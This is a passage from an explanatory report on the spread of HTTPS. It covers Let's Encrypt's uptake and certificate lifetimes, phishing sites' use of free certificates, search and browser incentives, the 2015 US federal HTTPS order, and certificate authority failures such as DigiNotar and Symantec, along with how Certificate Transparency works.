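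Free certificates also made automation more useful. If the chess club had to pay for each renewal, the client would need a payment card, and the site would break when the card expired. For a company hosting a million small sites, even a small fee per certificate would add up. StartCom had offered free certificates without full automation, and some CAs had automated parts of the job but charged for the certificates. Aas and colleagues think Let's Encrypt succeeded because it combined free certificates with full automation. They are judging their own project, but the rapid uptake by hosting companies supports their view.

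ISRG's money came at first from large donations by technology companies. Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla committed funds in late 2014, and corporate sponsors still provided 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018. Its sources have since become more varied, with sponsorships providing 40% of income in the first ten months of 2025, grants 24% and contributions 23% (ISRG 2025), though these figures also cover its other projects. ISRG has since announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers.

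Aertsen (2016) points out in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* that some sponsors had previously paid for their own certificates. He argues that together they were paying to serve small sites that a commercial CA would not have found worthwhile.

### Acceptance from the first day

A free certificate would have been useless to the club if browsers had rejected it. A new CA can apply to the root programmes, but even after they accept it, its root still has to reach people's devices, which could take years on Android.

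Let's Encrypt avoided the wait through an October 2014 agreement with IdenTrust. The IdenTrust root that signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate was already on the lists of Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, so even a browser released before Let's Encrypt existed could accept the club's certificate without an update. Let's Encrypt also created its own root, which all the major root programmes had accepted by August 2018.

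The history of a rival scheme called DANE suggests how much this mattered. DANE puts a site's key in the DNS, so the site needs no CA. Its designers published it in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but browsers had to change before a site could benefit from it. Aas and colleagues report that no major browser supported DANE and almost no web servers used it. It had other faults, but they consider the lack of browser support the main one.

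### The first year and after

Aertsen studied who used Let's Encrypt in its first year. He used public logs to collect every certificate it had issued, reduced the names to distinct domains (so that www.chessclub.example and chessclub.example counted once), and identified the organisations whose servers those domains pointed to. By September 2016 the certificates covered 4.4 million domains, about 2% of all known domains.

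Hosting companies accounted for 68% of these domains, and he could not classify another 29%. Three companies that had switched on certificates for their customers accounted for 47%. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, had 22%, the French host OVH 19% and the shop platform Shopify 6%. But about 9,000 of the 14,000 organisations with at least one certified domain had five or fewer.

At least 70% of the domain names that got a certificate still had one a year later, and most of the losses came at the first few renewals. Aertsen finds this unsurprising because so many of the names belonged to customers of big web hosts. However, his figures count certificates issued, and some may never have been used.

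By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. Its share among the million most popular sites had grown from 2% in July 2016 to over 25%. More recently, ISRG reported that the number of websites Let's Encrypt served rose from 492 million to 762 million in one year.

These totals are a poor measure of how much browsing Let's Encrypt protected. In the 2019 data, 58% of active names on HTTPS used its certificates, but it accounted for only 3.6% of the full TLS handshakes made by users of Firefox's test version. Among sites with HTTPS, its share was 35% in the top million and 5% in the top thousand. None of the top hundred used it until shortly before the study. Big sites already had certificates, often more expensive kinds. Three-quarters of the long-established popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had previously had HTTPS through another CA,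 but most of its users overall were new to HTTPS.

### Encryption that customers did not ask for

Most people with a website have no server on which to install Certbot. They rent space from a company that keeps hundreds of sites on one machine. Before 2015, many of these companies either offered no way to turn on HTTPS or expected customers to upload their own certificates.

Certificates took these hosts staff time as well as money. Whenever a customer joined, left, added a subdomain or moved between servers, the host might have to do more certificate work by hand. Once a host has connected an ACME client to its systems, the client can do this work automatically, and adding the hundred-thousandth site takes hardly more effort than adding the tenth.

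Many hosts also sold certificates as an extra, which gave them a reason not to offer free ones. Aertsen nevertheless found that since January 2016 over 90% of the certified domains at hosting companies had been on shared servers, where margins are thinnest. An old technical obstacle had also faded by then. Several sites can share one internet address only if the browser sends the site's name before the server chooses a certificate, and Internet Explorer on Windows XP never did this. By late 2016 XP had fallen to about 0.5% of use.

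By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Many smaller ones got it through cPanel, a control panel for managing web servers. The cPanel plugin had requested certificates for about half of the domain names that Let's Encrypt covered. Those certificates made up only 18% of the total because the plugin often put many names on one certificate.

| Network, January 2019 | Names using Let's Encrypt | Share of the network's HTTPS names |
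|---|---|---|
| Unified Layer (Bluehost, HostGator and others) | 33.8 million | 91% |
| OVH | 5.1 million | 60% |
| Amazon | 4.9 million | 60% |
| Squarespace | 4.9 million | 97% |
| Automattic | 4.3 million | 96% |
| Wix | 3.9 million | 85% |

The last column in these figures from Aas and colleagues helps separate certificates that a provider turned on for everyone from those that customers chose. At Squarespace and Automattic, where nearly every site used Let's Encrypt, the company had made the decision for all its customers. Amazon's customers arranged their own certificates, and a majority chose Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues attribute 34% of Let's Encrypt's names to the largest providers that automatically issued certificates to all their customers.

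Content delivery networks could do the same for their customers. Visitors connect to the network's servers, so the network needs a certificate for the customer's domain and can get one without the customer doing anything. In 2014 Cloudflare had turned on HTTPS for all its customers, including those who paid nothing. But delivery networks mostly used CAs other than Let's Encrypt. Aertsen found that they held under 0.1% of Let's Encrypt's domains, far fewer than expected. In 2019 Cloudflare served 13.2 million names, of which about 31,000 used Let's Encrypt.

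HTTPS through a content delivery network can protect less than a visitor would assume. The certificate covers the connection between the visitor and the network's server, but the connection from there to the website's server may still be plain HTTP.

### Short lifetimes

CAs traditionally sold certificates that lasted a year or more, but Let's Encrypt's have always lasted 90 days by default. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Manual renewal was kept practical because the tools were still new in 2015, and getting everyone onto HTTPS mattered more than getting everyone to automate.

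Short lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief who copies the chess club's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The CA can cancel the certificate sooner, but some browsers don't check for cancellations.

In 2019, 2.2% of the top-million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though Let's Encrypt certificates need more frequent renewal. Operators who automate may be more careful, but a program that renews a certificate every two months is probably also more reliable than a person who must remember to do it once a year.

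The default will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027, as announced in Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and to 45 days on 16 February 2028. Other CAs are also moving to shorter lifetimes, because industry rules will cap certificates at 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing after about two-thirds of the lifetime, which gives the following schedule:

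| Lifetime | Default from | Renew after about | Renewals a year | Days left if a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2015 | 60 days | 6 | 30 |
| 64 days | February 2027 | 43 days | 9 | 21 |
| 45 days | February 2028 | 30 days | 12 | 15 |
| 6 days | Optional | 4 days | 91 | 2 |

The interim 64-day lifetime is meant to help older setups that always renew on day 60. A participant in the forum thread *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs* notes that it gives their owners more time. These setups would renew a 64-day certificate four days before it expires, but they would leave a site with an expired 45-day certificate for about two weeks.

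Renewing by hand will still be possible when certificates last 45 days, but few people will want to do it twelve times a year. Let's Encrypt stopped sending reminder emails in 2025, partly because so many subscribers had automated renewal. Some operators can't easily automate it, for example because their employer won't let a program edit its DNS records. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* describes a method, planned for 2026, that would let them add one permanent DNS record instead of editing records for each renewal.

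Shorter lifetimes also make sites more dependent on their CA. If Let's Encrypt had to stop issuing for three weeks, certificates on the 90-day schedule would not expire, because they are due for renewal 30 days before expiry. On the 45-day schedule, certificates due for renewal in the first six days would expire before service resumed. Because ACME is an open standard, operators could switch to another CA that supports it, but hundreds of millions of sites would need to switch at about the same time.

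### Certificates for fraudulent sites

Domain validation doesn't test whether the applicant is honest, so a swindler who registers chessclub-payments.example can go through the same eight steps as the treasurer and get an equally valid certificate. Organisation validation would at least have required business documents, but a person has to examine those, so it could not have been free on this scale.

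Phishing sites moved to HTTPS quickly. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes quarterly figures. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017*, the security company PhishLabs examined 54,631 phishing sites and found almost a quarter on HTTPS, up from less than 3% a year earlier. The share was 58% by early 2019, according to Global Security Mag's *Phishing of SaaS and Webmail Brands Surpasses Phishing Attacks on Payment Brands*. It reached 84% in the last quarter of 2020, when only 66.8% of all websites had HTTPS, according to APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records*. The share then levelled off.

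Free certificates only partly explain why many phishing pages had HTTPS. John LaCour of PhishLabs said in 2019 that most phishing pages were on legitimate sites that attackers had hacked, which meant many had HTTPS simply because the real owner had installed it. That was less true by late 2020, when Jonathan Matkowsky of the security company RiskIQ thought that attackers had registered most of the domains themselves. Attackers also had a reason to want certificates, because from January 2017 Chrome labeled fake login pages without one "Not secure".

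It is harder to say whether Let's Encrypt in particular attracts fraud. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing and ordinary sites, 68.0% of the phishing sites and 38.3% of the ordinary ones had Let's Encrypt certificates, excluding sites on free hosting. That gap may partly reflect how well established the dataset's ordinary sites are. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026), a study of Denmark's .dk domains, found that Let's Encrypt and Google's CA, which also issues free certificates, together supplied 87.4% of the certificates on phishing domains, while Let's Encrypt alone supplied 87.6% of those on little-visited ordinary domains. This suggests that phishing sites use much the same CAs as other obscure sites.

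Critics wanted Let's Encrypt to reject some applicants. Vincent Lynch, an encryption specialist, looked at 15,270 certificates with "PayPal" in the name and concluded that 96.7% had gone to phishing sites, according to the forum post *Over 15,000 Fraudulent PayPal Certificates Issued to Phishing Sites*. Because a CA sees the name before it signs a certificate, these numbers make a simple name filter look attractive. Justin Jett of the network analytics company Plixer called for "some type of vetting process", quoted in Slashdot's *Let's Encrypt Criticized Over Speedy HTTPS Certifications*.

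Let's Encrypt had already replied before it opened, when Aas (2015) argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a CA knows too little about what a site contains. A scammer can get a certificate while the site is empty and add a fake login page later. Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly, and their browsers can block a single bad page, whereas a CA can only refuse or cancel a certificate for a whole domain. Aas and colleagues later asked whether a major news site should lose its certificate because an advertisement on one page contained malware.

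Aas also thought that refusals would achieve little unless every CA was strict, because a swindler turned down by one could try the next. His remaining argument is stronger now that browsers treat HTTP more strictly. When HTTPS was optional, a site that lost its certificate through a mistake could carry on without one. Chrome now asks users for permission before opening a site without HTTPS, so a CA that judged content would have considerable power over who can publish.

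These are good reasons not to make CAs responsible for policing fraud, but they don't show that free certificates did no harm. For years, a site with a certificate also got the browser's padlock, which people trusted more than they should have. In *Let's Encrypt are enabling the bad guys and why they should*, Helme defended issuing certificates to everyone and blamed much of the problem on the browser's security symbols, which had come to mean too many things.

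At first, Let's Encrypt checked each domain against Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, and refused any domain that Google had flagged. Aas described this as a temporary measure for people who were not yet comfortable with CAs giving up such checks. Let's Encrypt stopped checking on 10 January 2019.

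## Search ranking, restricted features and government mandates

Let's Encrypt made HTTPS free and fairly easy, but an operator whose site worked well over HTTP still needed a reason to switch. Browser warnings give operators a reason because visitors who see them may leave. Three other incentives don't depend on visitors noticing anything. A search engine can rank HTTPS pages higher. A browser maker can limit certain features, such as finding a visitor's location, to HTTPS pages. An authority over the operator, such as a government over its agencies, can order the switch.

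### The boost in search results

On 7 August 2014, Google announced in *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) that its search engine had begun to favour HTTPS pages. It called the change "a very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1% of searches worldwide and counted for less than the quality of a page's content. It said it might strengthen the signal once site owners had had time to switch.

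Outside analysts looked for a ranking benefit from HTTPS and could not find one. The search analytics company seoClarity tracked the results of 50,000 searches, covering 218,000 domains, for six weeks from 10 August. Perficient's *How Strong is HTTPS as a Ranking Factor?* (2014) reports that only 630 of the domains (0.3%) switched to HTTPS during those weeks, and that their pages fell very slightly in the rankings, by much less than the usual fluctuation. This fits what Google had announced. If the signal affected 1% of the 50,000 searches, it affected 500, and few of those would have included one of the 630 domains. Search Engine Land's *HTTPS URLs Have No Discernible Ranking Benefit In Google Currently* (2014) reports that Marcus Tober of Searchmetrics, another analytics company, also found no benefit. He thought Google either had not yet turned the signal on or had applied it too narrowly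 to show up in his data.

Some widely quoted figures on the growth of HTTPS in Google's results are weak evidence that the ranking boost had a stronger effect. The marketing software company Moz found that HTTPS pages made up 7% of first-page Google results just before the announcement and 32.5% by late June 2016, according to Search Engine Journal. But a site that already ranked well raised this figure simply by switching to HTTPS. Google also began listing the HTTPS version of a page by default in mid-December 2015, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz Report* (2016) notes, so some results became HTTPS results although neither the site nor its position had changed. A powerful boost should have produced a jump when Google introduced it, but the share rose only from 7% to 8% in the first week. When the share reached 50% in 2017, Moz attributed the growth to steady adoption, according to Search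 Engine Journal's *Half of Google’s First Page Results are HTTPS, According to Moz*.

Comparing pages at a single moment doesn't isolate the effect either. In 2015 Moz analysed 17,600 searches and found that HTTPS pages ranked slightly higher on average. The marketer Neil Patel points out that the correlation was weaker than the one for using Google Analytics, a visitor-counting tool. Presumably well-run sites are more likely to use both.

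### Why a weak signal could still matter

Site owners cannot see Google's ranking formula, so they act on what they believe about it, and Google had given them reason to expect a larger boost for HTTPS. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *34% Of Google Search Results Are HTTPS* (2016), Gary Illyes, the Google employee who had said in a conference talk that he was responsible for the boost, warned in June 2016 that the company could keep increasing it as HTTPS spread. Anyone who believed that had a reason to switch early, even if the boost was negligible at the time.

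Companies that sold HTTPS services passed Google's message on to site owners. DigiCert, a certificate authority (CA), told its customers in *Google Gives SSL-Secured Sites Search Ranking Boost* (2014) that certificates were now a ranking factor. In *Google Now Factoring HTTPS Support Into Ranking*, CloudFlare recommended its paid plans as a quick way to rank higher in Google's results. These posts don't show how many site owners acted on the advice.

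The best evidence that the ranking signal influenced a site comes from CNET, a technology news site. John Sherwood, an engineering executive at its parent company, told Google's 2017 developer conference that CNET began discussing a full move to HTTPS in late 2014 because of the signal, according to Justia. By early 2015 it had shelved the idea because its suppliers of advertising, video and content delivery were not ready. It resumed the project at the end of 2015 and finished in October 2016. The signal prompted CNET to consider HTTPS but did not remove the obstacles. This is one company's recollection, given at Google's own event.

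Few of the domains that seoClarity tracked switched to HTTPS in the ranking signal's first six weeks. The signal had been in force for 16 months when Let's Encrypt opened. In *The encrypted web is coming*, Helme (2016) found that the HTTPS share of page loads in Firefox had been growing by about one percentage point every four months before Let's Encrypt opened, and by about one point a month afterwards.

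Google never carried out its threat to strengthen the HTTPS ranking signal. Search Engine Roundtable (2017) reported Illyes as saying that the company had reconsidered the idea a few months earlier and "decided against it".

### What happened to sites that switched

Many site owners worried about losing search traffic more than they hoped to gain it. Moving to HTTPS changes every page's address, and a search engine has to connect each new address with the old one's reputation. In late 2014 Google's John Mueller acknowledged reports that sites had dropped in the rankings after switching, but said Google saw no connection with the move, according to Bruce Clay's *SMX East Liveblog*.

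Google later collected reassuring reports from large sites. *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (Felt and Schechter, 2016) quotes the retailer Wayfair and CNET as seeing no meaningful change in rankings or search traffic. The hotel search site trivago reported a slight increase in search traffic and no major effect on speed in Britain and Germany. Google was campaigning for HTTPS, so it was unlikely to choose a site that had done badly after the move. The seoClarity study is better evidence because nobody picked its 630 domains for their success. Its result, though disappointing to sites hoping for a boost, should have reassured those that feared a fall. Barry Schwartz, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, also moved two of his own sites in August 2014. Search traffic fell by 0.63% at one and 3% at the other over the following weeks. He attributed the larger drop to product announcements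 that had raised traffic in the earlier period.

The evidence on advertising is more limited. The Washington Post saw no material change in its revenue from Google's ad exchange. By then, all ads from Google's own sources worked over HTTPS, but ads that a publisher sold directly still needed adapting, so the Post's experience covers only the easier part of the problem.

### Functions that work only over HTTPS

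Browser makers could reach web developers more directly. In April 2015, Mozilla's *Deprecating Non-Secure HTTP* set out a plan to limit new browser features to secure sites after an agreed date, and to gradually remove existing features from non-secure sites. The stated aim was to "send a message to the web developer community". Richard Barnes, then Firefox's security lead, told worried readers that they could keep using HTTP, but that it would become "less awesome".

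New features were easy to restrict because no existing site depended on them. Chrome, for example, offered service workers only on secure pages from the start. These are scripts that a browser stores and runs in the background so that a site can work offline. Chromium's *Prefer Secure Origins For Powerful New Features* explains that they were restricted because of the control they give a site. If they worked over HTTP, an attacker on a café's wifi could plant one in a visitor's browser, and it would keep running after the visitor went home.

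HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, gave ordinary sites another reason to switch to HTTPS. Under the older version, a browser opens several connections to fetch the files that make up a page, while HTTP/2 can carry them all at once over a single connection. Browsers use HTTP/2 only over TLS, so operators who had long objected that HTTPS was slow now needed it to deliver pages as fast as possible. *TLS in HTTP/2* (2015), by the programmer Daniel Stenberg, calls this "a gentle pressure on sites".

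Withdrawing a feature that sites already used, such as geolocation, was harder. A page can ask the browser for the user's position, and over HTTP anyone on the network path can read the answer. Weinberger (2015), in *Intent to Remove*, proposed that Chrome stop answering such requests from HTTP pages. He reported that they occurred on about 0.03% of page loads, and that HTTP pages accounted for only about 6% of all use of the feature. But his colleague Mounir Lamouri replied that HTTP pages made a third of the requests for permission and received half of the permissions that users granted. Google's own search page, which asked many phone users for their location, had inflated the HTTPS share of total use.

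The engineers went ahead anyway, partly because sites already had to handle users who refused to share their location, and Chrome would treat HTTP pages as if the user had refused. Simon Pieters of Opera, whose browser shares Chrome's engine, suggested starting more gently, with a warning in the permission prompt that the connection was not private. Philip Jägenstedt, also of Opera, doubted that this would get sites to change, because text in a browser's interface is meant for users. It could not announce the removal of a programming feature, and web developers might overlook a vaguer message.

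Developers did notice when their own code was about to stop working. Chrome warned them in its developer console, a panel that ordinary users seldom open. By May 2015 people who built online maps were asking about the warning, according to *Using a secure origin with browser-based Geolocation* (AndyGup, 2015), a post on the forum of the mapping company Esri. On 20 April 2016, nine months before the first "Not secure" labels, Chrome 50 stopped giving users' locations to HTTP pages. Developers could overlook a grey label that visitors seldom complained about, but someone had to fix a store finder that no longer worked.

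Websites did not always have to adopt HTTPS to deal with Chrome's restriction on geolocation. Google's *Geolocation on secure contexts only* points out that only the page asking for the location had to be secure, and lists alternatives such as asking for a postcode. Store Locator Widgets' *Google Chrome geolocation update* describes how one small supplier kept its service working on customers' HTTP sites by guessing each visitor's location from their IP address, which is less accurate. Chrome did block one workaround, which was to request the location from an HTTPS frame embedded in an HTTP page.

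A browser maker that acts alone also risks losing users to a browser in which their favourite sites still work. A reader raised this objection to Mozilla's plan in 2015, and Mozilla itself wrote that the effort would work best if browser makers coordinated. Firefox was the last major browser to restrict geolocation. When its developers debated the change, they found that it would break 57% of the location requests Firefox handled, but only about 0.13% of page loads. One developer noted on Mozilla's bug tracker that the affected sites already failed in Chrome and Safari. The restriction was due in Firefox 55, in August 2017, and in its announcement Mozilla cited free certificates as one of the reasons.

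This pressure was strongest on sites that behave like apps. Trivago switched to HTTPS because it wanted a site that would work on unreliable connections, which required service workers, and CNET listed HTTP/2 and geolocation among its reasons. Felt and colleagues attribute the 2016 growth in HTTPS among top sites partly to demand for such features, but do not measure its effect. A personal blog or a holiday photo gallery needs none of these features, a point made in many of the 288 comments under Mozilla's post.

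Even a simple site, however, could lose information about where its visitors came from by staying on HTTP. When someone follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site the address of the previous page, but by default it leaves this out when the link leads from an HTTPS page to an HTTP one. Yelp's *Great HTTPS Migration* (2016) lists recovering this information as a reason for moving. As more sites switched to HTTPS, those still on HTTP lost more of it.

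### The federal order of 2015

*Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services* (Scott, 2015) was the clearest mandate. Tony Scott, the Federal Chief Information Officer, issued it from the White House on 8 June 2015. It required US federal agencies to serve all their public websites only over HTTPS, from launch for new sites and by 31 December 2016 for existing ones. Each site also had to send an HSTS instruction, which tells browsers to refuse plain HTTP for that site, for at least a year.

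The order covered every public page, even mundane ones. The Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, which reproduces the memorandum, explains that a single rule would prevent agencies from making inconsistent judgements about which browsing was sensitive. It also acknowledges that complying would take money and staff time.

18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) reports the results. 18F was a technology team inside the General Services Administration, which ran the public compliance dashboard. The federal figures below cover about 1,000 main executive-branch domains, such as gsa.gov.

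| | Federal domains, mid-2015 | Federal domains, end of 2016 | Million-site list, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support HTTPS | about 30% | about 75% | about 33% |
| Send an HSTS instruction | 2% | 43% | about 3% |

18F concludes that the policy was essential, but 18F had helped carry it out, and a list of a million mostly small sites is an easy comparison for government agencies with technical staff. Among the hundred top sites that Google tracked, which are a tougher comparison, support for HTTPS rose from 39% in January 2016 to 60% in May 2017, about half the federal gain over a similar period.

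The HSTS figures are harder to explain without the order. HSTS brings operators no visible reward, and few adopted it unprompted. Its use on federal domains rose sharply in December 2016, just before the deadline.

Many agencies still missed the deadline. Route Fifty's *Nearly one-third of federal websites haven’t converted to HTTPS* (2017) reported that 31% of the roughly 1,200 .gov domains on the dashboard had not finished converting. Coverage was lower among the 26,000 subdomains 18F could find, many of them abandoned or used only for testing. Most agencies of significant size lacked a complete central list of their subdomains.

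The memorandum set no penalty, but agencies that fell behind appeared on the dashboard, and the Department of Homeland Security sent reports directly to their security chiefs. 18F found that agencies responded to this, and it received many technical questions from staff who wanted to improve their results. EFF credits public scoreboards for the progress of federal agencies and of news sites, which were under no government mandate.

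### Strength, reach and penalties

| | Search ranking | Restricted features | Federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | A search engine that many sites depend on | Browser makers, preferably together | An authority over the site's owner |
| Which sites it reaches | Any site that wants search traffic | Sites that want the feature | Federal sites only |
| Strength | Too weak for outside studies to detect | Strong for those sites, close to nothing for others | Strong, but slow to reach neglected sites |
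| Cost of ignoring it | Perhaps losing a near-tie with a rival | The feature stops working or never becomes available | A bad mark on a public list |

The measures that reached more sites tended to have weaker effects. Google could influence nearly every site owner through search rankings, but a boost large enough to force them to adopt HTTPS would have pushed good pages below worse ones, giving searchers worse results. Withholding features from sites without HTTPS harms only those sites' visitors. The federal order had the largest effect on the sites it covered, but it applied to only about a thousand main domains out of many millions on the web.

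Only the browser makers tied their incentive to a proper check of the certificate. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) quotes Illyes confirming that a page with an invalid certificate still got the ranking boost, because the signal depended only on "https" in the listed address. 18F's scans counted a federal site as supporting HTTPS even if its certificate came from an issuer that browsers did not accept. Visitors to such a site would have seen a full-page warning in an ordinary browser.

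## Certificate authority failures and the withdrawal of trust

A browser's check of a certificate is only as reliable as the CA that signed it. If a CA certifies an impostor's key for a bank's domain, the check succeeds and the customer's browser connects to the impostor without a warning.

### Any CA can certify any domain

Browsers put almost no limit on which domains a CA may certify. The chess club's treasurer gets her certificate from Let's Encrypt, but a CA on another continent could also certify chessclub.example, and browsers would accept it. Choosing a careful CA therefore doesn't protect a site. An attacker can go to the most careless CA on the list, so every site's security depends on that CA.

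The risk of a forged certificate grows with the number of CAs a browser trusts. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts 43 CA owners in Chrome's root programme. As an illustration, if each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker obtain a forged certificate, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%.

Competition doesn't make CAs more careful, since careless checks seldom harm the site operators who pay for certificates. Keeping CAs careful is therefore left to the root programmes, and Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run the most important ones. These programmes require CAs to follow rules agreed in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, to pass regular audits and to report their mistakes. If a CA fails, a programme can block particular keys, refuse certificates issued after a certain date, or remove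 the CA's root altogether.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that sold certificates to businesses and issued them for the Dutch government. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into its public web servers, which ran outdated software, and over the next two weeks moved through the internal network to the machines that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but that hardware signed whatever DigiNotar's own computers sent it, so the intruder did not need to copy the keys.

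On 10 July the intruder made a certificate for *.google.com, which covers Gmail and every other Google subdomain. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, eventually counted 531 forged certificates, including ones for Skype, Microsoft and the CIA. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the forgeries it could find, but it missed the Google one. It did not tell the browser makers or the public about the break-in.

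Somebody then used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. When a user there opened Gmail, a machine on the network path answered in Google's place and presented the forged certificate. The browser accepted it and showed a padlock. The machine decrypted everything the user sent and passed it on to the real Gmail, so the user noticed nothing. It could collect passwords and the login cookies that would give access to the account later. Browsers often check with a CA whether a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's servers held a record of the victims' internet addresses, about 300,000 in total and nearly all in Iran. Nobody has publicly established who ran the interception, though few parties could have diverted so much of a country's traffic.

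The discovery was largely luck. Google had recently added to Chrome a list of the CAs allowed to certify Google's domains, a technique called pinning. In late August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Users of other browsers saw no warning, and most of the other companies for which the intruder had forged certificates had no such list in any browser.

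Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the state, but it dropped the exemption when Fox-IT found that the intruder could have reached those systems too. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week so that Dutch agencies could replace their certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the first removals.

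Another CA, Comodo, suffered a similar attack in March 2011, when an attacker used a reseller's account to obtain nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo revoked the certificates within hours and told the browser makers, who kept it on their lists of trusted CAs. The attack on DigiNotar was much larger, but DigiNotar's silence presumably also counted against it, since browser makers can't protect users from forged certificates they don't know about.

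### Certificate Transparency, step by step

Before 2013, a domain's owner had no reliable way to learn that a CA had certified the domain for somebody else. Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed after the DigiNotar attack, puts certificates into public logs that anyone can search. Logging works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft of it to several logs, which different organisations run.
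2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the final certificate and signs it.
4. Each log adds the certificate to the end of its list, and signs a short summary of the whole list.
5. When a user visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate carries valid timestamps from enough recognised logs. If it doesn't, the browser refuses to load the page.
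6. Programs called monitors read every new entry. If one of them finds a certificate for chessclub.example that the treasurer didn't request, it can alert her.

The summary in the fourth step makes it hard for a log's operator to cheat. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.

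To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the log supplies three hashes: those of the fourth certificate, the first pair, and the last four certificates together. Anyone can combine these with the third certificate and check whether the result matches the signed top hash. The length of this inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of certificates, so a log of a billion needs only about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's list begins with all of yesterday's, so a log cannot delete or rewrite an old entry without detection.

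Certificate Transparency still depends partly on log operators keeping their promises. Browsers generally check the timestamps during a visit and don't wait for an inclusion proof, so a dishonest operator could sign a timestamp and never add the certificate. Requiring timestamps from several logs makes this harder, since all of their operators would have to cheat. Transparency makes a forged certificate visible, often within a day, to anyone checking the logs, but it doesn't stop a CA from issuing one.

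CAs had little reason to publish their mistakes, so Google forced them to log their certificates publicly. Chrome required this for extended-validation certificates from 2015 and for all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. No law required logging, but a CA that skipped it would have been selling certificates that triggered a full-page warning in the world's most popular browser.

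Few of the other fixes proposed after DigiNotar caught on. In *Mission Accomplished?*, Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) scanned 193 million domains and found Certificate Transparency on 7 million. They concluded that only Certificate Transparency and a defence against forced downgrades to older versions of TLS had spread enough to improve the security of HTTPS overall. Few sites used the version of pinning that was open to all of them, and operators often set it up wrongly. A mistake could lock visitors out for weeks, and Chrome later dropped the feature. Certificate Transparency was easier to spread because CAs and logs can handle it without any work by the site's operator.

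### Expelling a large CA

DigiNotar was small, so removing it broke relatively few sites outside the Netherlands. But removing Symantec overnight would have put warnings on a large part of the web, because it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, according to Google.

In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec said its staff had made it for an internal test. It dismissed some employees and reported 23 test certificates in all. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec's count rose to 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, almost two years before other CAs had to.

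In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found another batch of improper Symantec certificates in the logs. The investigation showed that Symantec had not properly supervised four outside companies that it let approve certificates, which put at least 30,000 certificates in doubt. In March Google proposed to withdraw trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. Symantec called Google's statements exaggerated and misleading, but by August it had agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the company. Chrome rejected the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October.

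The removal therefore took about nineteen months from the first proposal. Mozilla delayed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not yet replaced their Symantec certificates. Browsers can expel a large CA, but its size gives it more time than DigiNotar had.

Entrust, whose customers included banks and governments, lost the trust of major browser makers in 2024 without any break-in or known forgery. In March it found that more than 26,000 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The rules gave it five days to cancel them. Entrust kept issuing such certificates for a while and resisted cancelling the existing ones on time, arguing that the fault was harmless and that its customers needed longer. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing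 years of broken commitments to improve. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions.

The missing link was harmless. The case against Entrust was that a CA that negotiates over a trivial fault may do the same over a serious one, when a delay of days matters. The argument is reasonable, but it shows that root programmes now judge how a CA behaves as well as whether its certificates are correct, and judgements about behaviour are much more subjective.

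Entrust's customers had an easier time than Symantec's because Chrome used log timestamps to keep accepting every certificate logged before the cut-off until it expired. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates, and in early 2025 it sold its certificate business to Sectigo, the renamed certificate arm of Comodo. Sites that renew through ACME can change CA even more easily. But no root programme has yet had to expel a CA on the scale of Let's Encrypt, and the Symantec case is only weak evidence that one could do so.

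### eMudhra's eight keys

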